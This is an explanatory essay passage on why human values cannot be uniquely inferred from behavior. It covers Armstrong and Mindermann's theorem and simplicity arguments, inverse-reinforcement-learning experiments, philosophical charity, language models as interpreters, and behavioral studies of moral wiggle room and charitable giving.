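### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, though without a theorem. He described an "easy goal inference problem" in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that even this problem was far from solved.

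Christiano argues that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". An AI system that has to do better than people must keep some parts of their behavior and correct others, and only a model of their mistakes can show which. Predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, doesn't help with this, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes.

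He doubted that a good error model would be easy to write down. People are not simply rational agents plus some noise, and the most principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is probably reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone wants. He expected that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as describing all of their behavior. He made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is good enough.

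A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, objected that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. This objection is fair for tasks in Christiano's narrow class, but it doesn't help with the smoker, because an assistant would have to improve on the smoker's behavior.

Christiano's table also covers everything the person would say. The smoker's statement "I wish I could quit" is one more entry, and an indifferent planner can produce it as easily as it produces the smoking. It may well be right to treat the statement as sincere, but doing so requires an assumption about how the smoker's values lead to speech.

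*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that records of a person can be insufficient to identify the best action. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce exactly the same archive of records about a person, but a different action is best in each. A procedure that uses only the archive has the same probability of choosing each action in both worlds. The probabilities of the two actions cannot add up to more than 1, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time. Adding more records of the same kind does not change this result, which applies only if the archives are indistinguishable. The paper notes that the result does not make learning someone's preferences impossible.

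### Looking for the simplest explanation

A planner that ignores all rewards is a strange theory of human psychology. Scientists usually use *Occam's razor*, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, to reject strange theories that fit the data. This is also the usual way around no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that Occam's razor fails here.

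They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print "10" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. An observer can turn this measure into a starting probability by halving an explanation's weight for every extra bit in its program.

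Suppose that the simplest planner and reward function that fit a person's behavior take a program of 10,000 bits. A slightly longer program can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The indifferent pair has a reward of zero and a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. The greedy pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that searches for the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs added. If the added instructions take at most 60 bits for each pair, none of the three needs more than 10,060 bits.

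By their Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations of the behavior in any programming language where such basic operations are short. Proposition 8 concerns the reversed pair. Two sign changes turn a sensible pair into its opposite, and the same two turn it back, so the two pairs are nearly equal in complexity.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Proposition 7 leaves open whether Occam's razor picks a wrong answer, because it is true in both of the following cases. If the sensible pair needs 10,500 bits, each degenerate pair starts with at least 2^440 times its weight, and the observer will conclude that the smoker values nothing, or values exactly what the smoker does. If the sensible pair is itself the 10,000-bit pair, the degenerate pairs may be up to 60 bits longer, and the sensible pair could start with 2^60 times their weight.

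Armstrong and Mindermann can exclude the second case only if the sensible pair is not close to the minimum. They call this claim Conjecture 9 and give three arguments for it, which they describe as mostly qualitative. Proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", and they note that anyone with such a definition would probably have solved the original problem.

The first argument is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about human biases. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values and errors would have to include how much of each bid was a mistake. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since the person never loses any value under the indifferent and greedy pairs and loses the same amount at every step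 under the anti-greedy pair.

Their second argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two judges divide the same policy into values and errors differently, each division contains information about the judge as well as the person being judged, and that information should take extra bits to describe.

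The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior and have not found one.

Each of these arguments has a weakness. The first shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for human behavior, which is also complex. The second assumes that extra information requires extra length. A program that computes behavior from values and biases contains more information than the behavior alone, but it could still be the shortest program that produces the behavior. In that case, the details about bias would add no length, and every degenerate pair would contain the sensible one. As for the third, physicists have not found a complete theory of the universe either, and few people take that as evidence that the true theory is needlessly complicated.

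Whether the conjecture holds therefore seems to depend on how brains work. If something like a set of values feeds into something like a planning process, the shortest description of a person's behavior may well include both. If behavior comes from many interacting processes, as Christiano thinks, the shortest description probably contains no part recognizable as the person's values. The second possibility seems more likely, but nobody has shown it.

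A NIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the submitted version of the paper, which stated the claim as a formal assumption. The reviewer thought the assumption was strong and poorly justified, and that the authors should limit the constant, which is 60 bits in the example above. With a large constant, "among the simplest" means little, because about 2^60 programs can be within 60 bits of the minimum. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation, and considered the simplicity argument much more novel than the regret bound, which was already in Everitt's paper.

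Proposition 8 doesn't need the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest of all, its reversal is only a few bits behind.

### The comparison with physics

A critic of the paper objected that its reasoning would also discredit Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws that determine what follows. This kind of explanation also has degenerate versions. For example, the universe might have started out empty, with a law that specifies every later event. Programs for such theories are only slightly longer than the simplest one, as in Proposition 7. Any theory also has a version with two cancelling minus signs, as in Proposition 8. Yet physicists prefer simple theories and do very well.

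Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior forever, yet an AI system that acted on one would do very different things from a system that acted on the other. In a short essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong contrasts this with an imaginary theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could distinguish that theory from general relativity, but an engineer could use either and build the same satellite. A commenter on the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. The coffee may be a mistake, due to a habit the person would like to break, or the mistake may be not taking heroin, since anyone who tried it would want more.

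The critic could reply that physicists care about more than prediction. They also ask what would have happened if the Moon had been twice as heavy, and the theory in which history simply happens absurdly implies that the tides would have been the same. But physicists can test such claims on other moons or in a laboratory. No experiment on the smoker's behavior can separate the five explanations, because they agree about what the smoker would do in every possible situation.

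A sensible planner-reward pair and its reversal still differ in length by a few bits. A strict search for the shortest program would choose the shorter one, and a difference of 20 bits would favor it by odds of about a million to one. But the difference depends more on the programming language than on the person. Engineers often describe planning as minimizing a cost function instead of maximizing a reward function, and neither version is more complicated, because nothing in a program marks a high number as good. In the smoker's table, the rules for the tempted and reversed planners have almost the same length.

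### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language used to write the programs. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their conclusion is false in some languages, because someone could design one in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Switching between two languages changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but for some pairs of languages that amount is arbitrarily large. Which languages count as reasonable is an old open question.

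A designer would have to know the sensible pair already to choose a language that gives it the shortest description. In other uses of Occam's razor, a badly chosen language does limited harm because data eventually outweigh its bias. Here all the rival pairs predict the same data, so more data cannot remove the bias.

Another suggestion is to count running time as well as length. The greedy pair then looks wasteful. Its planner finds the action with the highest reward by running the whole policy once for every available action, to check whether the policy would choose it. With 1,000 actions, this takes about 1,000 times as long as running the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither counts against the indifferent pair, which runs the policy once and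 doesn't use the rewards. For the other two pairs, they avoid the repeated runs by letting the planner read the code of the reward function. If the code has the form "1 for whatever the policy does", the planner runs the policy once and returns the result. Like Proposition 7, this shows that the degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum, but leaves open whether the sensible pair is closer still.

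Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair does not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Some people have proposed requiring the two halves to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them. For the smoker, the planner could choose smoking at home regardless of reward and the action with the highest reward on the ward, while the reward function assigns 1 to abstaining on the ward and 0 to everything else. The planner then accounts for the behavior at home and the reward function for the behavior on the ward, so the smoker is modeled as having no preferences about anything at home. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most such proposals come from a wish to escape the theorem and are not based on an understanding of planning or values. A balance requirement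 also has no effect on the reversed pair, since changing both signs leaves both halves about as complex as before.

### Whether this only restates Hume

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their first result as an instance of this, where behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

The comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is loose. The claim that a smoker values health more than cigarettes describes the smoker, and someone could accept it while denying that anybody ought to quit. If values are psychological facts, evidence other than a person's behavior might reveal them, and the theorem does not rule that out. Hume's gap applies more directly to the word "mistake". Calling the evening cigarette a mistake means that the smoker should have done otherwise, at least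 by the smoker's own standards, and a list of actions does not contain that judgment.

Hume's point also concerns what follows logically, and science rarely depends on strict deduction. We can't deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has, but a preference for simple explanations makes it reasonable to expect. The simplicity argument goes beyond Hume because it counters the hope that the same preference could lead from behavior to values. How far it succeeds depends partly on a conjecture, but its claim that every explanation and its reversal are nearly equally simple does not.

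In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong returns to the difference between predicting people and helping them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people treat each other, and even some machines, as having beliefs and desires because this makes them easier to predict. Any attribution that predicts well serves that purpose. Armstrong instead wants to attribute preferences in order to satisfy them, and the simplest set of preferences that predicts a person well may be a terrible one to satisfy.

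People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and they often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not get from observing behavior alone. These are beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise concludes that any method that works only from behavior must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

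## Assumptions and evidence that make the inference possible

An observer can get around the theorem by assuming something about people or by using evidence other than their behavior. Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions. One is that the observer knows what people want in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how they plan. The other is that people plan almost rationally, so the observer can start with a model of a rational planner and adjust it. Both approaches also assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks.

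### Learning how people plan

The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Gradient descent, the usual way of training such networks, changes the network's weights in small steps until its output matches the observed behavior. Gradient descent can also adjust the rewards while the weights stay fixed.

When some goals were known, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 tasks with the true rewards supplied, then held its weights fixed while inferring the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. When no goals were known, they first trained the network to copy a perfectly rational agent in 7,000 simulated tasks. They used this planner to make a first estimate of the rewards behind 8,000 observed policies, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to improve the fit.

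The tasks were 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares with rewards. The twelve simulated people were a rational agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, two types who misjudged risk, and a noisy version of each. The score is the true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| | Average over all twelve | Rational agent | Noisy naive discounter |
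|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 52.8 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 77.3 |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 98.5 |
| Learn both, from a rational start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 75.8 |
| Learn both, without a rational start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact near-rational planner, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 47.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network that approximates it. Their results support this for the six people without noise. Even for the noise-free naive discounter, the exact planner scored 96.1 with the wrong assumption, while learning from known goals scored 91.1. But the exact planner did very badly on some of the noisy people, and it averaged lower than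 either learning method.

### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

Without the rational start, learning both together earned almost nothing but predicted behavior better. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the rational agent's actions, compared with 63.6% with the rational start. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of those actions but recovered the best rewards.

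Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this result. Training searches for any planner and reward function that together reproduce the behavior, and the data don't require high rewards to match what the person wants. The network can learn to head for squares with low rewards, or to store much of the behavior in its own weights. The pair then predicts well, but anyone who uses the rewards to choose where to go will end up at the wrong squares. The score was 2.6% for all twelve people, which suggests the inferred rewards had very little to do with what each person wanted.

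Starting from a rational planner helps because the network initially plans toward high reward values, and later training changes this only modestly. It would not help with a smoker who always smokes at home and never on a hospital ward. A rational planner already fits this behavior perfectly if smoking at home has a high reward, so training has no error to correct.

Learning from tasks with known goals avoids this problem only if the person makes the same kind of mistake in those tasks as in the others. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different areas of life. Watching the smoker drive to work would show how they plan a route, but might show nothing about how they handle temptation.

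Sport offers clearer examples of known goals. Rawat and Rust describe a model in which a tennis server gets a payoff of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, so the server's choices become evidence about the server's beliefs. The analyst still has to assume that the server wants to win, which is easy to accept for a professional but less so for a parent playing a child.

Later work has made more progress when the goals are known than when goals and biases must be learned together. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* extends its method from small grids to scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, but still uses known rewards and simulated drivers. Hong and colleagues used real players in Lunar Lander, but they built their more accurate planner by copying the players, so they did not have to separate the players' biases from their values.

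### People who improve with practice

An observer could instead assume that people get better at pursuing what they value. A diner at a new restaurant may order badly at first, but after fifty visits their usual order probably reflects their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning.

The researchers first assume only that the person's average loss shrinks toward zero. If R is the reward function and aₜ is the choice at time t, this means that

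T × R(best action) − Σ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, for example, the diner loses at most 10 units over 100 meals but at most 100 over 10,000, so the average loss per meal falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

An observer who wants to choose well for this diner can order whatever the diner had last time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T), barely more than the diner's own. In tasks with several states, the observer copies the last action taken in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus f(T).

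But the observer can't learn how the diner ranks the other dishes. Suppose the diner orders soup every time. Soup may be worth 1 and everything else 0, or all the dishes may be equally good. The diner has no regret in either case, so the observer can't tell which is true and wouldn't know what to order if the restaurant ran out of soup. The researchers prove that for any method of estimating the rewards, there is a learner of this kind for which the error doesn't shrink, however long the observer watches.

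A diner who keeps making Boltzmann errors reveals more. In the second model, the diner's estimates of the rewards approach the truth, while the noise level β stays the same. The observer calculates the share p(a) of past choices that went to each dish and sets

R(a) = (1/β) × (ln p(a) − average of ln p)

If β is 1 and the shares are 70% for soup, 20% for salad and 10% for stew, the estimated rewards are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. The diner's early mistakes distort these numbers, but the distortion shrinks as the record grows. The researchers prove that the average error shrinks toward zero if the diner learns fast enough and no dish becomes too rare. They only conjecture similar guarantees for predicting the diner's choice probabilities. The observer also has to know β.

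Both models assume that experience moves people toward what they value, and their learners see the reward of each action immediately. But a smoker feels the pleasure of a cigarette at once, while the disease may be decades away. Habit can also be mistaken for learning. Someone who goes from one cigarette a week to twenty a day would look like a learner discovering how good cigarettes are.

### Putting a limit on people's mistakes

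Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require anyone to improve, or to follow a particular planner. The observer only states a limit, ε, on how much each person loses by not choosing perfectly. A reward function r remains possible if

best total under r − person's total under r ≤ ε

The observer applies this test to several people with the same values and keeps the reward functions that pass for all of them. Adding another person can only shrink this set.

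Suppose two siblings have the same values, but one smokes on 90 evenings in 100 and the other on 10. Let g be how much more an evening of abstaining is worth to them than an evening of smoking. If g is positive, the heavier smoker loses an average of 0.9g per evening. If g is negative, abstaining is the mistake, and the heavier smoker loses an average of 0.1|g|. The lighter smoker loses 0.1g in the first case and 0.9|g| in the second.

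If the observer allows the heavier smoker a loss of up to 0.45 and the lighter smoker a loss of up to 0.09, g must be between −0.1 and 0.5. Most of this range favors abstaining. If the observer swaps the two limits, the range becomes −0.5 to 0.1, and most of it favors smoking. The siblings behave the same way in both cases, and only the observer's opinion of which one chooses better has changed.

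The set also always includes g = 0, which makes everything the siblings do equally good. To avoid such uninformative answers, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that most favors the observed behavior over a policy the observer believes is much worse. With the original limits, comparing the siblings with someone who smokes every evening gives g = 0.5, while comparing them with someone who never smokes gives g = −0.1. The choice of comparison, too, depends on what the observer already thinks about smoking.

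The method works well when different people are good at different things. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20×20 grid with twenty portals, where each simulated person knew how to use only one. They took the policy that was best under the true rewards and measured how far it fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard maximum-entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

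They found a similar advantage when training a language model to use arithmetic tools with five imperfect teachers, each of whom knew one tool. The trained model preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method. But combining people helps much less with a mistake they all share. For example, a thousand smokers who give in at the same rate, with the same limit on their losses, narrow down the possible values no more than one such smoker does.

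Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. Checking inferred values this way requires cases where the right answer is already known.

A set of possible reward functions may still be enough for some purposes. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data. An observer who needs only one of those predictions does not have to identify the person's values.

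### Testing people instead of watching them

Practice can also fail because people misread their own experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. After each try, the user updates a belief about the option chosen. The user tends to pick the option that looks best, with some randomness to allow exploration. The observer sees the user's choices but not the outcomes.

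In one version, the user mistakes some outcomes for others at fixed rates. If u is the chance of seeing a success as a success, and v the chance of seeing a failure as a success, an option with a true success rate of μ appears to have a rate of

uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, an option that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 50% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 70%, so the user comes to prefer the worse option. Someone with accurate perception would behave the same way if the real rates were 50% and 70%. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can tell these two users apart better than a coin toss.

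Their second version models confirmation bias. The more confident the user is that an option is good, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. Some users then stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds.

An observer who can control outcomes can expose this bias by making the favored option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, when the observer could force users to keep trying the option, it could identify biased users with 95% accuracy after about 16 failures. When users were free to switch, reaching that accuracy took about 27 rounds, but an unbiased user suffered fewer than 10 forced failures on average.

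The two proofs concern different biases, so they do not show that intervention succeeds exactly where observation fails. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias. They also show that forced failures reveal nothing about fixed misperception when v = 0, because the biased user then sees every failure correctly.

The theorem still applies when the observer can intervene, because it already allows the observer to know how the person would respond to any situation, including sixteen failures in a row. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that users want successes and that their biases take a particular form. A diner who returns to a restaurant after sixteen bad meals may be misremembering them or may like the waiter. Biechy and colleagues mention habits and changing goals among the other possible explanations.

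They also consider sixteen forced failures far too disruptive for real use and argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes. Giving people true information, such as the shopper's report on forced labor, is a gentler test and deceives nobody.

### Looking inside the poker player

Another source of evidence is how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player who calls with a full house while her opponent, Bob, bets confidently. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing.

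In one thought experiment, Alice is playing poker against Bob and might be running either of two programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if the chance is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who could read the code would see that Alice is trying to win if she is running the first and trying to lose if she is running the second.

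A reader can infer Alice's values from her program only if its variable names mean what they appear to mean. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, and her program calculates a number x from his behavior and calls his bet when x is below one half. She wants to win if x is her estimated chance of losing, but she wants to lose if x is her estimated chance of winning. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the *symbol grounding* problem, and it is harder for a brain, which has no variable names.

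The reader could compare x with the results of many hands. If x is usually high when Alice wins and low when she loses, x probably represents her chance of winning. This inference assumes that an internal quantity represents whatever it reliably tracks, which seems safer than assuming near-perfect rationality.

Even then, the reader would know more about Alice's beliefs than about her values. A program that calls when the chance of winning is low might belong to someone who wants to lose, or to someone who wants to win but wrote an inequality sign backwards. Researchers might find one brain signal that follows what the smoker judges best and another that follows the urge to smoke. That would support a temptation model, but they would still have to decide which signal represents what the smoker values.

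### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers have tried to spell out the assumptions people rely on when they interpret each other. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis studied an extreme case, *radical interpretation*, in which the interpreter starts without knowing what another person believes, wants, or means by any word.

Davidson describes a friend who sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is a different kind of two-masted sailing boat. The friend may have misjudged the boat, or may use the word "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Different combinations of belief and meaning can explain the same remark, much as different combinations of planner and reward function can explain the same behavior.

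Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, an interpreter should assume that other people are mostly consistent and that most of their beliefs are true, as far as the interpreter can judge. If a friend with good eyesight and a clear view seems to call something by the wrong name, it is more charitable to suppose that the friend uses the word differently than that the friend has misjudged what they see. Davidson thought charity was unavoidable, because a mistake makes sense only against a background of mostly true beliefs.

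Lewis set out a similar problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, including what happens inside him, and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl should mostly believe and want what the interpreter thinks he ought to, given the life he has had. Under another principle, *rationalization*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

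These principles exclude most of the five explanations of why the smoker smokes at home but not on the ward. The indifferent planner gives the smoker no reason to do anything. The anti-greedy and reversed planners make the smoker pursue whatever the smoker wants least.

That leaves two explanations, and the principles favor different ones. Under the greedy planner, the smoker has a good reason for every cigarette, but also a desire to smoke that many interpreters would think unwise. Under the tempted planner, the smoker sensibly wants to abstain but acts against that wish every evening. So charity rules out the strange explanations but does not settle whether the smoker is weak-willed. Davidson believed that people sometimes act against their better judgment, so his principle can't require everyone to be perfectly rational.

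Charity also depends on the interpreter's own views about what is worth wanting. Asking the smoker avoids some of this difficulty, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. They also cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases.

### Language models as interpreters

Nobody has written down all the assumptions people use to interpret each other. Language models may have learned many of them, because their training text is full of people describing each other's motives, lapses and regrets. Horter and colleagues relied on this when they had a language model judge which human answers reflected a bias.

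Language models can overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues compared predictions from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large dataset of human choices. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average payoff more consistently than they do. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the size of this error may have changed.

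Biechy and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a judge of confirmation bias. When given only the choices of users with fixed misperception, it did no better than chance, as the researchers' proof implies. When also given the outcomes the observer had forced in the confirmation-bias test, its yes-or-no verdicts were right up to 68% of the time. Its confidence scores were more informative, at best rating a biased user higher than an unbiased one in 92% of pairs.

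The model itself also showed a form of the bias. Biechy and colleagues had it play the part of a user and gave it a history in which an option had mostly succeeded. It then reported up to 35% of failures as successes.

Liu and colleagues found that the models' inferences about why people made particular choices closely matched human inferences. Their explanation is that people also tend to assume that others act rationally. A language model could therefore interpret the smoker much as most people would, and make the same mistake.

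## Telling a moral lapse from a missing moral value

People also fail to act on their moral values. Suppose a fundraiser knocks on a man's door and asks for $10 for a children's hospital, and the man says no. His refusal has at least four possible explanations.

| The value is | What is going on | Part of the model | What might change his answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | He doesn't care about sick children he will never meet | Reward function | Nothing about the hospital |
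| Outweighed | He cares, but he needs the $10 for rent | Reward function | A smaller request, or more money |
| Overpowered | He thinks he should give, but the urge to keep the money wins | Planner | A request made well in advance |
| Kept from mind | He threw away the hospital's leaflet so as not to think about it | Beliefs and attention | Facts he can't avoid |

The man has acted on his values if the value is absent or outweighed, but he has lapsed if it was overpowered or something kept him from thinking of it. Temptation models describe the first kind of lapse. The second is a matter of belief, as with the shopper who hadn't read the label.

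### A refusal and a pledge

In a made-up example, a fundraiser comes to a man's door and asks him to give to a hospital. An observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that the man cares about the hospital and has a strong will, 0.4 that he cares but has a weak will, and 0.3 that he doesn't care. The man refuses. A week later, the fundraiser asks him to pledge $10 from next month's pay, and he agrees.

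| | Before | Chance of refusing | After the refusal | Chance of pledging | After the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares, strong will | 0.300 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.9 | 0.087 |
| Cares, weak will | 0.400 | 0.8 | 0.516 | 0.8 | 0.826 |
| Doesn't care | 0.300 | 0.9 | 0.435 | 0.1 | 0.087 |

The observer's probability that the man cares falls from 0.70 to 0.56 after he refuses, then rises to 0.91 after he pledges. A weak-willed man who cares and a man who doesn't care would both usually refuse, so the refusal does little to tell them apart. The pledge is much more informative because the observer assumes that people who don't care rarely pledge.

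That assumption and others like it determine the answer. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| What the observer assumes | Cares, after the refusal | Cares, after the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| People who don't care pledge 60% of the time | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| People who don't care pledge 90% of the time | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Weak-willed people who care refuse only 30% of the time | 0.36 | 0.82 |
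| Everyone who cares has a strong will | 0.21 | 0.70 |

If people who don't care pledge 90% of the time, the pledge slightly lowers the probability that he cares. The observer in the last row, who doesn't allow for weakness of will, takes the refusal as strong evidence that he doesn't care.

The man's behavior can't show which row is right, but experiments on giving can help because they test how people respond when researchers change the request and keep the charitable cause the same.

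### Giving when the facts can stay hidden

Some people may avoid thinking about a value they hold by choosing not to learn how their actions affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this by having people divide money with a stranger. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. In a second version, choosers saw only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make A better for both people. They could find out for free by clicking a button.

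Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that 74% of choosers chose the even split when they could see all the payments. When the stranger's payments were hidden and A was in fact the selfish option, only 37% did. About half of the choosers never clicked to reveal them, and all of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 75% chose the even split.

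People who chose to look were therefore about as generous as people who were told the payments regardless. This implies that people who didn't look would also have shared about three quarters of the time if they had seen the payments. On these figures, not looking is almost no evidence about whether someone would share when informed. In the example of the shopper who doesn't read the label, this is the case where knowing and caring are independent.

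Larson and Capra repeated the experiment with 54 students, half of whom made the choices. They replaced the button with two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out, and they arranged the payments so that the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share of even splits still fell, from 78% to 22%. Fear of the experimenters' disapproval therefore can't fully explain why people share when the payments are visible.

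The effect is smaller across the wider literature. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants in total. Of these participants, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people had it.

Some people may leave information hidden for reasons unrelated to selfishness. A person who isn't paying attention will take the larger payment, and so will someone who dislikes weighing one person's gain against another's. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had the same people make several kinds of choice to separate these motives. Their data came from 878 participants.

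When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 61% chose the generous option whether or not they could avoid seeing the charity's payment, and 19% chose the selfish option both times. Another 17% were generous when they saw the payment and selfish when they could leave it hidden. About 3% did the reverse, so some of the 17% may simply have been inconsistent.

When their own money was at stake, 23% of participants left the charity's payment hidden. But 20% also left a payment hidden when dividing money between two charities, where they had nothing to gain, and 13% did so even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other. Pesch and colleagues compared each person's choices across these situations. They estimated that, when participants' own money was at stake, about 21% of the decisions to stay ignorant fit a search for an excuse, about 33% fit inattention,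 and 19% fit a dislike of trade-offs. Much of the rest came from people who were selfish even when they had the information.

They also measured participants' general concern for others. People who were generous only when informed scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish, which suggests they hold the value weakly. Less concerned people were also more likely to stay ignorant when their own money was at stake. The shopper's unread label is therefore probably weak evidence that she doesn't care about forced labor, since she may just have been inattentive. These results are a better guide than the original experiment's figures because they come from a much larger sample and include a separate measure of concern.

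People may look for an excuse to act selfishly for different reasons. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fear of looking selfish, a belief that selfishness is more acceptable in the situation, and a wish to avoid guilt. Someone who expects to feel guilty probably holds the moral value to some degree, but someone who only fears looking selfish may not hold it at all.

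### Giving because someone asked

Apparent generosity can mislead an observer too, because some people give to avoid the discomfort of saying no. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago to collect for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick to decline the visit.

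We would expect people who enjoy giving to make a point of being at home, and people who give only under pressure to avoid the visit. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. That share was 9% lower with a plain flyer and 23% lower with a flyer with the box. The plain flyer didn't reduce giving, but the box cut the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the other charity. The drop came from gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by mail or online, although people could have used either option to give without meeting the fundraiser.

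DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted a model in which people get satisfaction from giving but also feel discomfort when they give too little in front of the fundraiser. The discomfort is greatest when they give nothing and falls steadily to zero at some acceptable amount. They estimated that refusing outright felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the fundraiser was collecting for the hospital and $1.44 when it was for the other charity.

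For example, suppose the acceptable amount is $10, so each dollar given relieves 37.5 cents' worth of pressure. A woman values a dollar for the hospital at 70 cents.

| | Satisfaction | Money given | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $10 | $7 | −$10 | $0 | −$3 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 | −$3.75 |
| Misses the visit | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

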